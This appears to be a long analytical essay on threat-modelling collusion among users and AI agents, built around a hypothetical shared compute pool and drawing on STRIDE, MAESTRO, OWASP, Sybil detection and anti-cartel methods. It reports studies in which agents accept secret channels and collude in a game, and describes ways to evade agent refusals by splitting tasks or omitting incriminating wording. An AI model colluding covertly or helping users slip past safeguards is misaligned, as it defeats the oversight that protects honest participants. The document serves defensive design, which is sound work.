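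An agent that is willing to collude still needs a partner that agrees. When GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice, it picked Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and because Claude always refused, only 3% of its offers led to an active alliance. A few agents that reliably refuse could therefore disrupt collusion between agents in a mixed group. Agents that refuse would be less of an obstacle to human colluders, who can choose their partners by phone and switch to a different model if an agent won't cooperate.

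The researchers also let four small models keep playing with the tools they had accepted. In the bluffing game, a player can challenge the previous player's claim, and colluders with a secret channel stopped challenging their partners. Their overall challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 80% of the secret messages revealed the sender's cards, and 74% contained a promise not to challenge.

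The same number of players took part with and without the channel, so this comparison comes close to measuring the added effect of coordination, at least for small models in one game. Once the agents could talk, they worked out much of the collusion for themselves. The results for secret advice are weaker evidence of this, because the advice included an instruction that partners not challenge each other.

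Zeng and Rudzicz did not test what an agent does when its own user asks it to collude, but their results on wording suggest that colluding users could avoid many refusals by leaving the incriminating part out of their instructions. A member of the compute pool could tell his agent to give two other members high ratings because they have been reliable partners. An agent that didn't know about the phone call would have no particular reason to refuse such a normal instruction.

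## The static level: components, permissions and trust boundaries

An agent told to rate two partners highly has little reason to refuse, so the pool's designer can't rely on the agents to stop colluders. The designer can still limit what a high rating achieves. An analyst can use static threat modelling to find where such limits are missing, working from the design alone, before the pool has any members.

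OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, organises threat modelling around four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did enough. To answer the second question, analysts usually split the system into components, find the trust boundaries, and go through a checklist of threats at each boundary, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*.

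### A diagram of the compute pool

Analysts usually start with a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: people or systems outside the analyst's control, processes that act on data, stores that hold data, and flows that carry data between them. In the compute pool, the users are outside the analyst's control, the agents and the pool's own software are processes, and the message board, rating store and ledger are stores.

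Take the version of the pool in which members also trade computing time and every trade produces a rating. Suppose that anyone with an email address can register, and that the rating store keeps each member's running average but not the individual ratings. The data flows are then:

1. Each user gives instructions to an agent.
2. Agents post notes on the message board, where all the other agents can read them.
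3. Agents pay into the pool and trade with one another. The pool's software records this in the ledger, which every agent can read.
4. After each trade, the two agents rate each other, and the ratings go to the rating store.
5. After each round, the pool's software reads the averages and removes any member below 0.5.

The main trust boundary lies between the members' agents and the pool's software. Notes, payments and ratings cross it. The software checks that a payment has arrived before recording it, but it accepts notes and ratings without checking them. The colluders' phone call is not on the diagram because it doesn't pass through any part of the system.

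### STRIDE

The usual checklist is STRIDE, which Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, credits to Microsoft. Each of its six letters stands for a category of threat. A process can be exposed to any of the six, but a data flow is mainly open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The table applies each category to the pool.

| Threat | Meaning | Question about the pool | Answer |
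|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | Can one person pass for several members? | Yes, by registering several email addresses |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Can a member alter the ledger? | No, only the pool's software writes to it |
| Repudiation | Acting and then being able to deny it | Can a member deny having given a particular rating? | Yes, because the store keeps only averages |
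| Information disclosure | Revealing data to people who should not have it | Who can see each member's payments? | Everyone, by design |
| Denial of service | Preventing others from using the system | Can members shut out somebody who has paid? | Yes, with enough low ratings |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one should not have | Can one member outvote the rest? | Yes, because nothing limits the ratings per pair |

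Honest agents need to see the payment ledger to spot cheats, but colluders can use it to check that their partners have kept their agreements.

The lack of a limit on ratings is a plain design fault. An analyst can find it by examining the flow into the rating store and asking who may write to it, how often, and how much each entry counts. Suppose one user's agent trades nine times with an honest member and rates it 0 each time, while the other eight members each trade with the victim once and rate it 1. The victim's average is 8/17, or 0.47, and it loses its place. The user can do this alone, as long as the victim keeps agreeing to trade. If the pool averaged each rater's scores first and then averaged across raters, the nine zeros would count once and the victim would have 8/9.

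That repair does not address accounts that are not tied to individual people. Suppose a person who already has one account opens nine more and contributes nothing from any of the ten, while the other nine members are honest. Each of the ten accounts gets nine ratings of 1 from the others and nine of 0 from the honest members, and the average of 0.5 is just enough to stay in the pool. The pool turns the honest members' 90 units into 270 units of computing time and splits them among 19 accounts. Each honest member gets 14.2 units instead of 30, and the owner of the ten accounts gets 142 without contributing. The static analysis shows that registration lacks a check, but not who holds the accounts.

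### Attack trees

STRIDE produces a list of separate weaknesses, and an attack may combine several of them. Attack trees, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, show the combinations. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, then breaks each of those down in turn. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one. Others are joint requirements, and the attacker needs them all. This tree is for a member who wants to keep a place in the pool without paying:

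- Change the ledger, with the help of an administrator who can edit it; or
- keep an average rating of at least 0.5, by one of these means:
  - six members rate one another 1, if each pair's ratings count once;
  - two members trade with each other eight times a round, if every trade counts;
  - one person runs ten accounts;
  - three members rate one another 1 *and* persuade three honest agents that a fault swallowed their payments; or
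- return under a new account after each exclusion.

Schneier attached costs to the lowest branches so that analysts could find the cheapest attack. For collusion, attaching the people who could carry out each step is more useful. Where branches are alternatives, the analyst takes the one that needs the fewest people. Where the attacker needs several branches, adding their numbers can overcount the people needed, because one person may be able to carry out steps in two of them.

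### MAESTRO and the OWASP lists

Huang reviewed STRIDE and five other established methods and found that none dealt adequately with interactions between agents. One gap he names is collusion, by which he means secret coordination between agents towards a malicious goal, such as manipulating prices. His alternative, MAESTRO, divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the ecosystem where agents interact with users and other applications. The analyst works through a list of threats for each layer, then looks for attacks that cross layers, ranks the threats and plans countermeasures.

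The seven lists have no separate entry for collusion, but they include some of the colluders' methods. The list for the ecosystem layer includes false ratings that promote malicious agents or discredit honest ones. Elsewhere, Huang describes attackers who create fake agent identities to gain influence over a market or a vote.

The search across layers is probably the most useful addition for the pool. A false note on the message board belongs to the data operations layer and a false rating to the ecosystem layer, and two teams working separately might each decide that their problem was tolerable. But three colluders can combine the note and the ratings to expel an honest member. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, expands the seven layers to ten and makes identity management a system-wide concern.

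OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but organises its own work around a catalogue of threats, which it later applied to multi-agent systems in its 2025 guide. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, a third-party playbook based on that guide, summarises the catalogue in 15 entries. Colluding users could use many of them, including memory poisoning, identity spoofing and the poisoning of messages between agents. The entry closest to collusion is "human attacks" on multi-agent systems, which covers people who exploit agents through crafted requests. The summary doesn't distinguish one person doing this from several working together.

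The playbook adds threats that are not in OWASP's official catalogue, including emergent collusion between agents and failure to keep the users of a shared agent apart. According to its page on single-agent systems, analysts can safely give agent collusion a low priority. This MAESTRO advice makes sense for agents, since a single agent has no other agent to collude with, but an analyst who follows it could easily overlook several users colluding against the agent they share.

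*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a shorter OWASP list in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes four of the ten risks as insecure messages between agents, failures that cascade from one agent to others, misplaced human trust in agents, and rogue agents. Either a coalition or a lone attacker could exploit any of these weaknesses.

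Before that list appeared, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, had compared the guide with 17 kinds of threat drawn largely from research on multi-agent security. They judged that it missed ten and partly covered seven, including emergent collusion. In their view, the guide covers the loss of trust between agents but not agents that approve one another's work for mutual gain, such as a checker that accepts everything a worker produces because both then score well. Colluders in the pool do much the same when they trade high ratings.

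Two of the missing threats are also relevant to collusion. In the first, agents develop private signals that filters don't detect. In the second, attackers divide a job between agents that each stay within their own rules, so the whole job isn't visible to any one safeguard. The second threat is the closest the proposal comes to user collusion, because the attackers might be several people, but its example involves two models, with no mention of who directs them.

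In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats on a three-point scale. OWASP's agentic work came first, with 65.3% coverage. The nine threat categories include identity, memory poisoning and trust exploitation but not collusion, so OWASP's lead is not evidence that it covers collusion well. Nguyen and colleagues also state that no framework covers a majority of any category, which is hard to reconcile with the 65.3% unless that figure is an average score rather than a share of threats covered. The threats came from about 1,700 candidates that a generative AI model proposed for experts to review, so the choice of threats is also open to question.

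### The smallest coalition

An analyst could work through all these lists without learning how many people an attack needs. For collusion this is the most useful number to know, and an analyst can get it from the permissions:

1. List the actions that need protection, such as paying out money or expelling a member.
2. For each action, list every combination of permissions that makes it possible, and note which steps have to come from different people.
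3. For each combination, find the fewest users who hold all the permissions between them.
4. Take the lowest of these numbers.

In symbols, let P(u) be the permissions of user u, and let W be a combination that is enough for the action. A coalition S can carry out the action if

W ⊆ ⋃ P(u), taking the union over every u in S,

and if S contains enough different people for the steps that require them. The smallest coalition is the smallest S that works for any W.

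Suppose the ten colleagues who share an office agent can make a payment only when one person requests it and another approves it. The smallest coalition that can steal money this way has two members. Adding a second approver raises the minimum to three, provided that the new approver is independent. This means that the two approvals must come from different people, neither of whom made the request, and that neither approver can use the other's account or appoint the other. A manager who can appoint both approvers could give the jobs to two accounts of her own and steal the money alone.

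Accountants have long used this principle, which they call separation of duties. Clark and Wilson brought it into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They acknowledged that it works except when employees collude, and suggested choosing the people for each operation at random, so that conspirators can't count on handling the same transaction. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (2004), Li, Bizri and Tripunitara examined rules that require at least k users for a task, and showed that checking whether a system obeys such a rule can be computationally hard, though it is easy in an office of ten, where there are only 1,023 possible groups to try.

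Selecting approvers at random can make collusion much harder. Suppose a payment needs two approvals, and the requester has two accomplices among the ten approvers. If the requester can choose who approves the payment, the three can steal whenever they like. If the system picks the two approvers at random, there is only a 1 in 45 chance that it picks both accomplices. The requester can keep trying, but each failed attempt puts a fraudulent request in front of at least one honest approver.

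In the compute pool, the size of the smallest coalition depends on the faults that STRIDE exposed. With one rating per pair and one account per person, six users can collude to keep their places without paying, and five can expel a member who has paid. If the ratings from every trade count, two users are enough to avoid paying and one is enough to expel a member. If people can open unlimited accounts, one person can do either. A designer can therefore compare repairs by how many more accomplices an attacker would need after each one. These counts don't measure whether an attack is worthwhile, and withholding payment usually isn't worthwhile for the group of six.

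### Agents that do an accomplice's job

When agents carry out some of the steps, an attack can need fewer colluding users than it appears to on paper. Suppose the office agent can both request and approve payments because it does each job for different colleagues. If it doesn't check whose authority it is using, one user can get it to do both. OWASP calls this the confused deputy problem, in which a user tricks an agent with more privileges into using them on the user's behalf. OWASP recommends giving the agent only the permissions a task needs, and checking that whoever requests an action is authorised to do so.

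Permissions can also spread between agents. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt give the example of a checking agent that starts to carry out tasks because it has inherited permission to do them. If that agent was meant to be the independent approver, whoever controls it can now both make and approve a payment.

Nguyen and colleagues describe weaknesses in how requests are approved. Some systems carry out a request automatically if nobody responds in time, so a request that arrives on a Friday with a two-hour limit goes through before anyone returns on Monday. Other systems summarise a request so briefly that the approver can't see what it will do. In their example, the approver sees only "Update customer record" when the request would directly change a live database. In the office, either fault would let one person do what was meant to take two without needing an accomplice, because the colleague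 who should check the request is absent or doesn't know what it does.

Calculating the smallest coalition twice is therefore useful, first assuming that agents and approvers do their jobs, then assuming that every agent believes what it reads and every approver is too busy to check carefully. The two answers can differ a good deal. In Anthropic's vending experiment, one journalist got past both the shopkeeper and its supervisor.

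### How structure changes the success of attacks

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) measured how much a system's structure affects its security. They gave the same harmful tasks to a single agent and to 12 arrangements of several agents, and scored them all the same way. The tasks involved using a web browser, writing code or operating a desktop computer. The attacker was one malicious user who typed in the request, so the study is not evidence about coalitions. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that agents running GPT-4o completed in some of the arrangements.

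| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator with two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four agents with no coordinator | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

In the browser tests, splitting the work between two specialists nearly quadrupled the share of harmful tasks completed. The specialists also did slightly better on harmless tasks, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the problem. Hagag and colleagues think the specialists complied because each received only a small instruction, such as to fill in one form, and couldn't see what it was for. When the coordinator passed the work to a single executor instead, the system completed only 5% of the harmful tasks.

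The agents without a coordinator could all see the whole task, which may be why they refused most of the browser requests. The chain did worst in the coding tests. Its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested a program in turn, and a harmful request probably looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. The desktop figures are less reliable because 4.5% of 44 tasks is only two tasks.

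The results also depended on the model. GPT-4o is an old model, and the newer GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement. Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% with a single agent to 40% with two specialists. Giving all the agents a shared memory did not reliably help either. The researchers tried six combinations of structure and task with GPT-4o and found a consistent improvement in one, a worsening in two and no clear effect in three.

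Colluding users could try to split a task themselves. One might ask for a list of customers, another for a template letter and a third for a way to send it in bulk, each through a different agent, so that no agent receives more than one part of the plan. Hagag and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that it could work, at least against models that recognise harm only when given the whole request. It might also work against a shared agent that uses the defence Patlan and colleagues proposed, which gives the agent the history of only one task at a time. Separating the histories may make it harder to detect that the three tasks are related.

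It seems sensible for an analyst to mark on a diagram which components see a whole request and which see only part of it. But the analyst can't determine from the diagram which structure is safest, because the ranking changed from one kind of task to another. Diagrams may be more useful for predicting how far harmful content spreads. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt cite NetSafe, a 2024 framework whose developers scored networks of agents on their structure alone. Networks with better scores lost less performance when the developers injected malicious prompts.

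### Colluders who stay within their permissions

The main objection to static analysis of collusion is that colluders may never exceed their permissions. The requester is allowed to request payments, the approver is allowed to approve them, and members of the pool are allowed to give one another a rating of 1. Each STRIDE category describes something going wrong at a particular element, but an analyst could inspect every element here and find it working as designed. Tampering, for instance, means changing data without permission, and the colluders have permission to submit ratings.

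Better identity checks would not help with this. In *The Agentic Kill Chain*, Piccardo, Italiano and Martino point out that Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for delegating tasks between agents, verifies who is making a request but cannot check why. They are concerned about attackers who take over a trusted agent, but the same gap protects colluding users, whose identities and credentials are genuine.

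The objection is right that static analysis can't tell a corrupt approval from an honest one, because the two look the same in the design. But it can still find the conditions that make collusion possible. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), emergent collusion between agents comes from shared state and privileges, and does not need explicit joint planning. A data-flow diagram records which stores and privileges are shared. The designer can also remove some of these conditions without knowing anybody's motives. For example, counting each pair's ratings once works equally well against two conspirators, two friends who admire each other, and one person with two accounts.

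An ordinary organisation has too many of these conditions to remove them all. A company with 50 people who can request payments and 20 others who can approve them has 1,000 possible pairs who could steal together. If it requires two approvers, it has 9,500 possible trios. The second approver still helps. If each employee independently had a 2% chance of being willing to steal, the company could expect 0.4 willing pairs but only 0.08 willing trios. Willingness isn't independent, though, because people tend to conspire with friends, relatives and colleagues who share a grievance. The diagram doesn't show these relationships, so a trio of relatives looks the same on it as a trio of strangers.

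## The social level: identities, relationships and motives

A fraudulent payment at a company might need three employees, one to request it and two to approve it. If each is independently willing to steal with a probability of 2%, the chance that all three are willing is 0.0008%. If they are siblings, and each approver joins with a probability of 50% once the requester is willing, the chance rises to 0.5%, 625 times higher, although nobody's permissions have changed.

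A static model records what each account may do. A social model adds facts about the people:

- who stands behind each account, and whether one person holds several;
- who knows whom, through family, work or past dealings;
- who gains if the system fails or a particular member loses their place;
- who can claim authority over an agent, and how the agent can check the claim;
- who would inform on the others, and what it would cost them.

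The fourth question would have helped with Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeper agent, which accepted minutes from an invented board meeting. An analyst who had asked it might have given Claudius a list of the real directors and prevented customers from editing it. The third question matters when a plan looks pointless from inside the system. For example, five members of the compute pool gain no computing time by expelling the other five, but one of them may sell computing time elsewhere.

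An operator can check some facts about users against records but can only guess at others, especially motives. Guesses about motives can reasonably inform which safeguards to build, but they are a poor basis for accusing anyone.

### The 4C framework

In *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026) argue that security research treats agents too much as software and too little as participants in a society. In their 4C framework, the Core layer covers the system an agent runs on, including its tools, memory and permissions. Connection covers how agents communicate, delegate work and decide whom to trust. Cognition covers how an agent forms its beliefs, goals and plans, and Compliance covers laws, organisational rules and records of who authorised what.

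Abuadbba and colleagues warn in their introduction that agents may collude, but they do not list collusion among any layer's threats. The Connection layer comes closest, with threats such as impostors, manipulated handoffs and rogue agents that appear cooperative. For rogue agents, they cite research on secret collusion, but their example involves a single malicious helper misleading a coordinator.

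Connection also contains the most useful advice for the pool. Abuadbba and colleagues recommend treating it as a warning sign when several agents repeat a claim that none has independently verified. If three members say that a fourth faked its payments, the pool should check the ledger before counting their agreement as evidence. Compliance helps by requiring approval for sensitive actions and keeping records that investigators can use later.

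Like static analysis, Core can limit what colluders' agents can do. Cognition offers less protection, because a colluder's agent may have accurate beliefs and pursue exactly the goal that its user gave it. The user has the bad motive, and none of the four layers covers users' motives or friendships. The paper discusses people who approve actions, grow tired or bypass policy, but mainly as weak points in a system rather than as conspirators. The framework is also conceptual, and metrics and tests are left to future work.

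### One employer, a federation or nobody in charge

The compute pool could belong to a single company or to ten companies that have signed an agreement, or it could be open to anyone with an email address. The rules and data-flow diagram might be the same in all three cases, but the operator's knowledge of the members and power over them would differ. Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems along these lines into singular governance, federated governance and open environments.

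Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. It usually also knows who its employees are, who manages whom and which of them have complained. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability do not deter agents. These sanctions can still deter the people who direct agents if the organisation's logs connect each action to a person.

Reid and colleagues first discuss collusion at the federated tier, where participants' interests diverge. They use "collusion" to mean agents finding a strategy that helps their own goals but breaks the shared rules. The participants needn't be separate companies, because they allow an "organisation" to be a division or even a team. Two sales teams in the same firm that share an office agent and compete for one bonus may therefore have a federated problem.

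In a federation, each participant sees only its own side of a transaction. Suppose a buyer's employee and a supplier's employee are old friends, and they instruct their agents to agree an inflated price. Each company can read its own agent's log but might not know about the friendship. The report recommends a shared identity system that links every agent to a responsible party, a common log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and records that each participant signs. A signature commits a participant to a record but does not prove that the recorded event happened, so two colluders could sign matching false records.

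A participant may also have little desire to catch its own agents colluding. Reid and colleagues point out that collusion usually benefits the organisations whose agents collude and harms customers. They therefore want the shared agreement to make monitoring compulsory.

In an open environment, no authority can require everyone to have a verified identity, so an agent can cheat and come back under another name. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 each. If each agent had a vote, running 88 of them would be an attack, though it isn't one in itself.

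For open environments, the report advises organisations to treat every unknown counterparty as a possible adversary, limit what is at stake and prefer trusted infrastructure. This is sound advice for a company protecting itself, but it doesn't solve the pool's problem, because members who refuse to rely on one another can't buy computing time together.

### Finding accounts that belong together

If nobody has verified the members, the operator can look for patterns in their ties. Most such methods are designed to find Sybil identities. They treat accounts as points in a graph and ties as lines, and search for a group with few lines to the rest. *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) sets out the usual assumptions. One is that fake accounts have few ties to honest ones, because a tie reflects trust that takes effort to earn. Another is that honest accounts are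 "fast-mixing", meaning that somebody who starts at one of them and follows ties at random could soon be almost anywhere among them.

Suppose members one to six of the compute pool all trade with one another, as do members seven to ten. The only trade between the two groups is between members six and seven. An investigator who trusts member one starts there and follows a random tie at each step:

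1. The first step leads to member six with probability 1/5.
2. From member six, the next step crosses to member seven with probability 1/6. After two steps, the walk is therefore in the second group with probability 1/30, or about 3%.
3. After three steps, the probability is about 5%.

A very long walk would spend about 30% of its time in the second group. The gap between 5% and 30% shows how narrow the connection is. SybilGuard, a 2006 detection scheme, uses random walks in this way, while the later SybilInfer uses statistical inference to estimate where the honest region ends.

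The method finds a division in the graph but doesn't identify which side is dishonest, so the result depends on starting from an honest account. If the investigator had started from member eight, members one to six would have looked like the suspicious group.

Fake accounts on real social networks may not form a separate group. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) examines more than 100,000 fake accounts that the researchers' detectors found on Renren, a Chinese social network, and another 560,000 that Renren had caught. Very few had ties to other fake accounts, and most of those ties were accidental. The researchers concluded that existing defences were unlikely to work. The pool may be a little easier to protect than Renren, because its fake accounts need good ratings from one another to survive, and those ratings leave a trace.

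Real people who collude are harder to find with this method than fake accounts. If members seven to ten joined years ago and trade with everybody, their ties to honest members are genuine, so the first assumption fails and there is no narrow connection to detect.

Researchers have tried to improve on simple friendship graphs. *Social Media Identity Deception Detection* (2021) describes a method that runs random walks through both friendships and activity. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*, add information about which users tend to refuse friend requests from fake accounts. They choose a limited number of users to check for this resistance, which notably improved several existing detectors. Resistance is less informative about a long-standing member who turns dishonest, since even a careful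 user may have had good reasons to accept him.

Further clues include several accounts using the same device, payment card or internet address, or acting within seconds of each other. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who automate account registration and cycle through accounts to get around limits on AI services.

Innocent people can produce the same clues. Suppose members seven to ten share an internet address, pay at nine every evening and give one another perfect ratings. They could be one person or four conspirators, but they could also be a family with one router, or a work team whose agents came from the same supplier with the same default schedule.

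Such false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases. An operator of many pools might find 1,000 close groups like this one, of which 50 are cheating. A detector that flags 90% of the cheating groups and 10% of the innocent ones would flag 45 cheating groups and 95 innocent ones. If the operator expelled every flagged group, about two-thirds of the expulsions would be wrong.

Comparing ratings with payments would be safer. A family that pays its share has done nothing wrong by rating itself highly, but four members who give perfect ratings to partners that never pay should have to explain why.

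The pool could also reduce a close group's influence without deciding whether it is guilty, by averaging the group's ratings of any member into a single rating. Under the original rules, six colluders who withheld payment kept their places because each received five good ratings out of nine. Under the new rule, each would have one good rating from the group and four bad ones from the honest members, so their average would be 1/5 and the pool would exclude them. Four relatives who paid would keep their perfect scores, but their ratings of another member would count as one rating instead of four. This is much less unfair to them than expulsion, but the rule still relies on the detector to group the right accounts.

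### Methods from the fight against cartels

Governments have long experience of catching companies that secretly fix prices or rig bids. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts their methods into five groups and proposes a version of each for AI agents. The last column of the table applies these methods to the people in the compute pool.

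| Method | Against human cartels | Proposed for AI agents | Against colluding pool members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans on bidding, prison | Lower scores, loss of tools, exclusion | Exclude the person, including under any new account |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first firm to confess, rewards for insiders | Immunity for the first agent to report, bounties for watching others | Let a colluder who brings evidence keep their place |
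| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical checks on bids, then closer investigation | Logs of messages and actions, random audits, replays without communication | Compare ratings with payments |
| Market design | Sealed bids, limits on announcing future prices | Delayed feedback, changing partners, a mixture of models | Share computing time in proportion to payment |
| Governance | Independent observers, signed declarations, staff rotation | Separate oversight from operation, test in stages, keep a shutdown switch | Give the ledger to someone with no stake in the pool |

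Idowu and colleagues did not test these proposals themselves, though other researchers have found that penalties reduce collusion in simulated markets.

One of the main difficulties is working out who or what is responsible for collusion. When trained agents drift into collusion, investigators may be unable to tell which part of the training caused it, or whether the agents represent what they are doing as collusion. Colluding users at least know what they agreed, and a log may show what they told their agents, but an instruction to rate two partners highly is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Users can also blame their agents, and will occasionally be right, because agents sometimes collude without being asked.

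Changeable identity also lets a developer whose "Model A" has lost its reputation change it slightly and release it as "Model A.1". Idowu and colleagues see no settled point at which a modified agent becomes a new one. When users collude, the operator can avoid that question by sanctioning the person, whatever agent they use next, but must then recognise the person when they return.

The methods can also interfere with each other. If the pool published payments a month late, colluders would struggle to check that their partners had kept an agreement, but honest agents would notice cheats a month late. Giving members new pseudonyms every round would make stable alliances harder, but it would also make reputations useless. Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication may leave a colluder with no way to report the others. They add that harsh penalties may discourage legitimate cooperation,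 which would defeat the pool's purpose.

### Paying colluders to inform

Leniency is meant to turn colluders against each other. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, one member, MAN, paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. According to Idowu and colleagues, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

A similar offer in the pool needs a reward large enough to outweigh what the informer gives up. Take the version of the pool in which three colluders use fake trades to keep their places while they pay nothing. If the honest members keep paying, each colluder gets 31 units a round, one more than under full cooperation. Suppose a colluder values each round at 0.9 times the round before, either from impatience or because the pool might close. This number is the discount factor. The value today of one extra unit in every round is

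1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A colluder who informs before the next round, keeps their place and returns to full cooperation therefore gives up 10 units, so any reward above 10 makes informing worthwhile. If the pool expelled the informer along with the others, the informer would have only 10 units a round and would give up 21 a round, so the reward would have to exceed 210 instead of 10.

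The calculation changes if the colluders expect someone to expose them. Each would lose 20 units a round from the round after exposure, a loss with a present value of 180 units, while another round of collusion gains them only 1. Once the chance of exposure in a round rises above 1 in 180, a colluder is better off informing, even without a reward. At that level of risk, they would also be better off stopping than continuing, but a colluder who only stops can still lose their place for earlier cheating.

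This calculation relies on several assumptions, including how patient the colluder is. A more patient colluder, with a discount factor of 0.99, values the extra unit at 100 and would need a reward ten times as large.

Retaliation can raise the reward an informer needs much further. The pool could promise secrecy, but if it expels two colluders and keeps the third, the two will know who informed. In a coalition of six, the five former partners could also rate the informer 0 and have them excluded, unless the pool removed the five before the next ratings. If the informer loses L units through retaliation, the reward has to exceed 10 + L. For siblings or close colleagues, L may include the loss of a family or a job, which no pool could afford to compensate.

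A reward also attracts false reports. Suppose the reward is 11 units, and the pool expels any member it catches making a false accusation. Membership is worth 200 units more than being outside the pool, so lying for the reward is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below about 5%. Even mediocre checks would deter most members who want only the reward, but they might not deter a competitor who gains from the victim's exclusion, or a coalition whose members corroborate each other's false accusations.

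Idowu and colleagues expect reports by AI agents to be hard to verify, because an agent may offer only a summary or a probability, whereas a human informer could hand over emails. Colluding users can provide such evidence, including private chats missing from the pool's logs. The operator still has to check whether the chats are genuine.

Members might even collude to collect the reward. Suppose three friends withhold payment for one round, gaining a total of 3 units, and one then reports the other two for 11 units. If the pool only fines the two, the friends lose money as a group only if each fine is more than 7 units. Expulsion would be enough to deter people who value their places, but not one person who controls all three accounts, reports two of them and opens two more the next day. A leniency scheme can therefore become a source of income for colluders it can't turn against one another.

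### Proof of personhood and privacy

Proof of personhood would close this loophole by limiting each person to one basic credential, from which all their agents would derive their identities. Reid and colleagues list it among the foundations for resisting Sybil attacks. In the earlier example, a person with ten accounts received 142 units of computing time without giving anything in return. With one account per person, the pool would soon exclude them.

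Three real people with three valid credentials could still collude. An attacker could also pay other people to lend their credentials. This would make a Sybil attack more like user collusion, which helps the defender somewhat because each lender wants payment and might inform on the attacker.

How much privacy users lose depends on how the proof works. Many services already rely on state documents, phone numbers or payment cards to stop people opening extra accounts. Reid and colleagues note that such checks are hard to scale. They also leave the operator with a list of names that it could leak or misuse, and they shut out people who lack the right documents. If everyone used the same credential everywhere, companies could combine their records and track a person across services. Informers would have particular reason to worry, since they may need to hide from their former partners.

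Selective disclosure could reduce the harm. It uses cryptography to prove one fact without revealing the rest, so an agent can show that it has enough money without giving its balance. Similarly, a new member could join this pool under a name they used nowhere else and prove that they had not already joined. The operator would know that ten accounts belonged to ten different people, but not who those people were.

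Such privacy also protects colluders to some extent. Someone expelled from one pool could join another with a clean record, and an investigator could not see that four members were relatives or worked for the same competitor. Technical standards for such credentials exist, but according to Reid and colleagues, no widely trusted body issues them for agents, and revoking them remains difficult.

How much proof of identity a group demands should depend on who its members are and what someone could gain from an extra account. An employer already knows its staff, and ten friends can recognise one another without a cryptographic credential. The case for a credential is much stronger in a pool that is open to strangers and gives every account an equal share of computing time. If the pool instead shared computing time in proportion to payment, it could need less personal information, because an account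 that paid nothing would receive nothing. But if each account could vote to expel others, the pool would still need a way to stop one person from voting through several accounts.

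## The interaction level: games, simulations and live tests

The amount three siblings in the compute pool could take before anyone stopped them depends on how each side responds to the other. If the agents follow simple rules, analysts can work this out on paper. Otherwise, they need simulations or live tests.

### Ten rounds in the compute pool

To describe collusion as a game, the analyst specifies:

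- the players, and which of them form the coalition;
- what each player can see before it moves;
- which players can communicate privately;
- what each outcome is worth to each player, including any money from outside the system;
- how many rounds there are, and whether the players know which is the last.

The analyst then fixes how the honest players behave and looks for the coalition's best reply. If S is the coalition, s its joint strategy and h the strategy of everyone else, the coalition chooses s to maximise

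∑ Uᵢ(s, h), summed over every member i in S.

The harm is what the others lose compared with full cooperation:

H = ∑ [Uⱼ(full cooperation) − Uⱼ(s, h)], summed over every player j outside S.

Adding up the members' payoffs assumes that they can share the proceeds. If they can't, a member who does badly under the best joint plan may refuse to follow it.

In the version of the pool where the ratings from every trade count, the three colluders do best by withholding everything if the seven honest agents each contribute 10 units per round for ten rounds. For every unit withheld, the colluder who keeps it gains 1 unit, while the three colluders together lose 0.9 units of computing time. As in the one-round game, the seven honest members lose a total of 63 units a round.

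Three users who withhold independently have no partners to rate them highly, so the pool excludes them after the first round. The honest members lose 63 units in total, then go back to getting 30 units each. Three colluders who keep one another's ratings high stay for all ten rounds, and the honest members lose 630 units. Coordination therefore adds 630 − 63 = 567 units to the loss.

Each row of the table after the first changes one assumption.

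| Assumption changed | Harm from three independent users | Harm from three colluders | Added effect of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 630 | 567 |
| The pool discovers the fake trades and excludes the colluders after round five | 63 | 315 | 252 |
| Excluded users can rejoin at once under new names | 630 | 630 | 0 |
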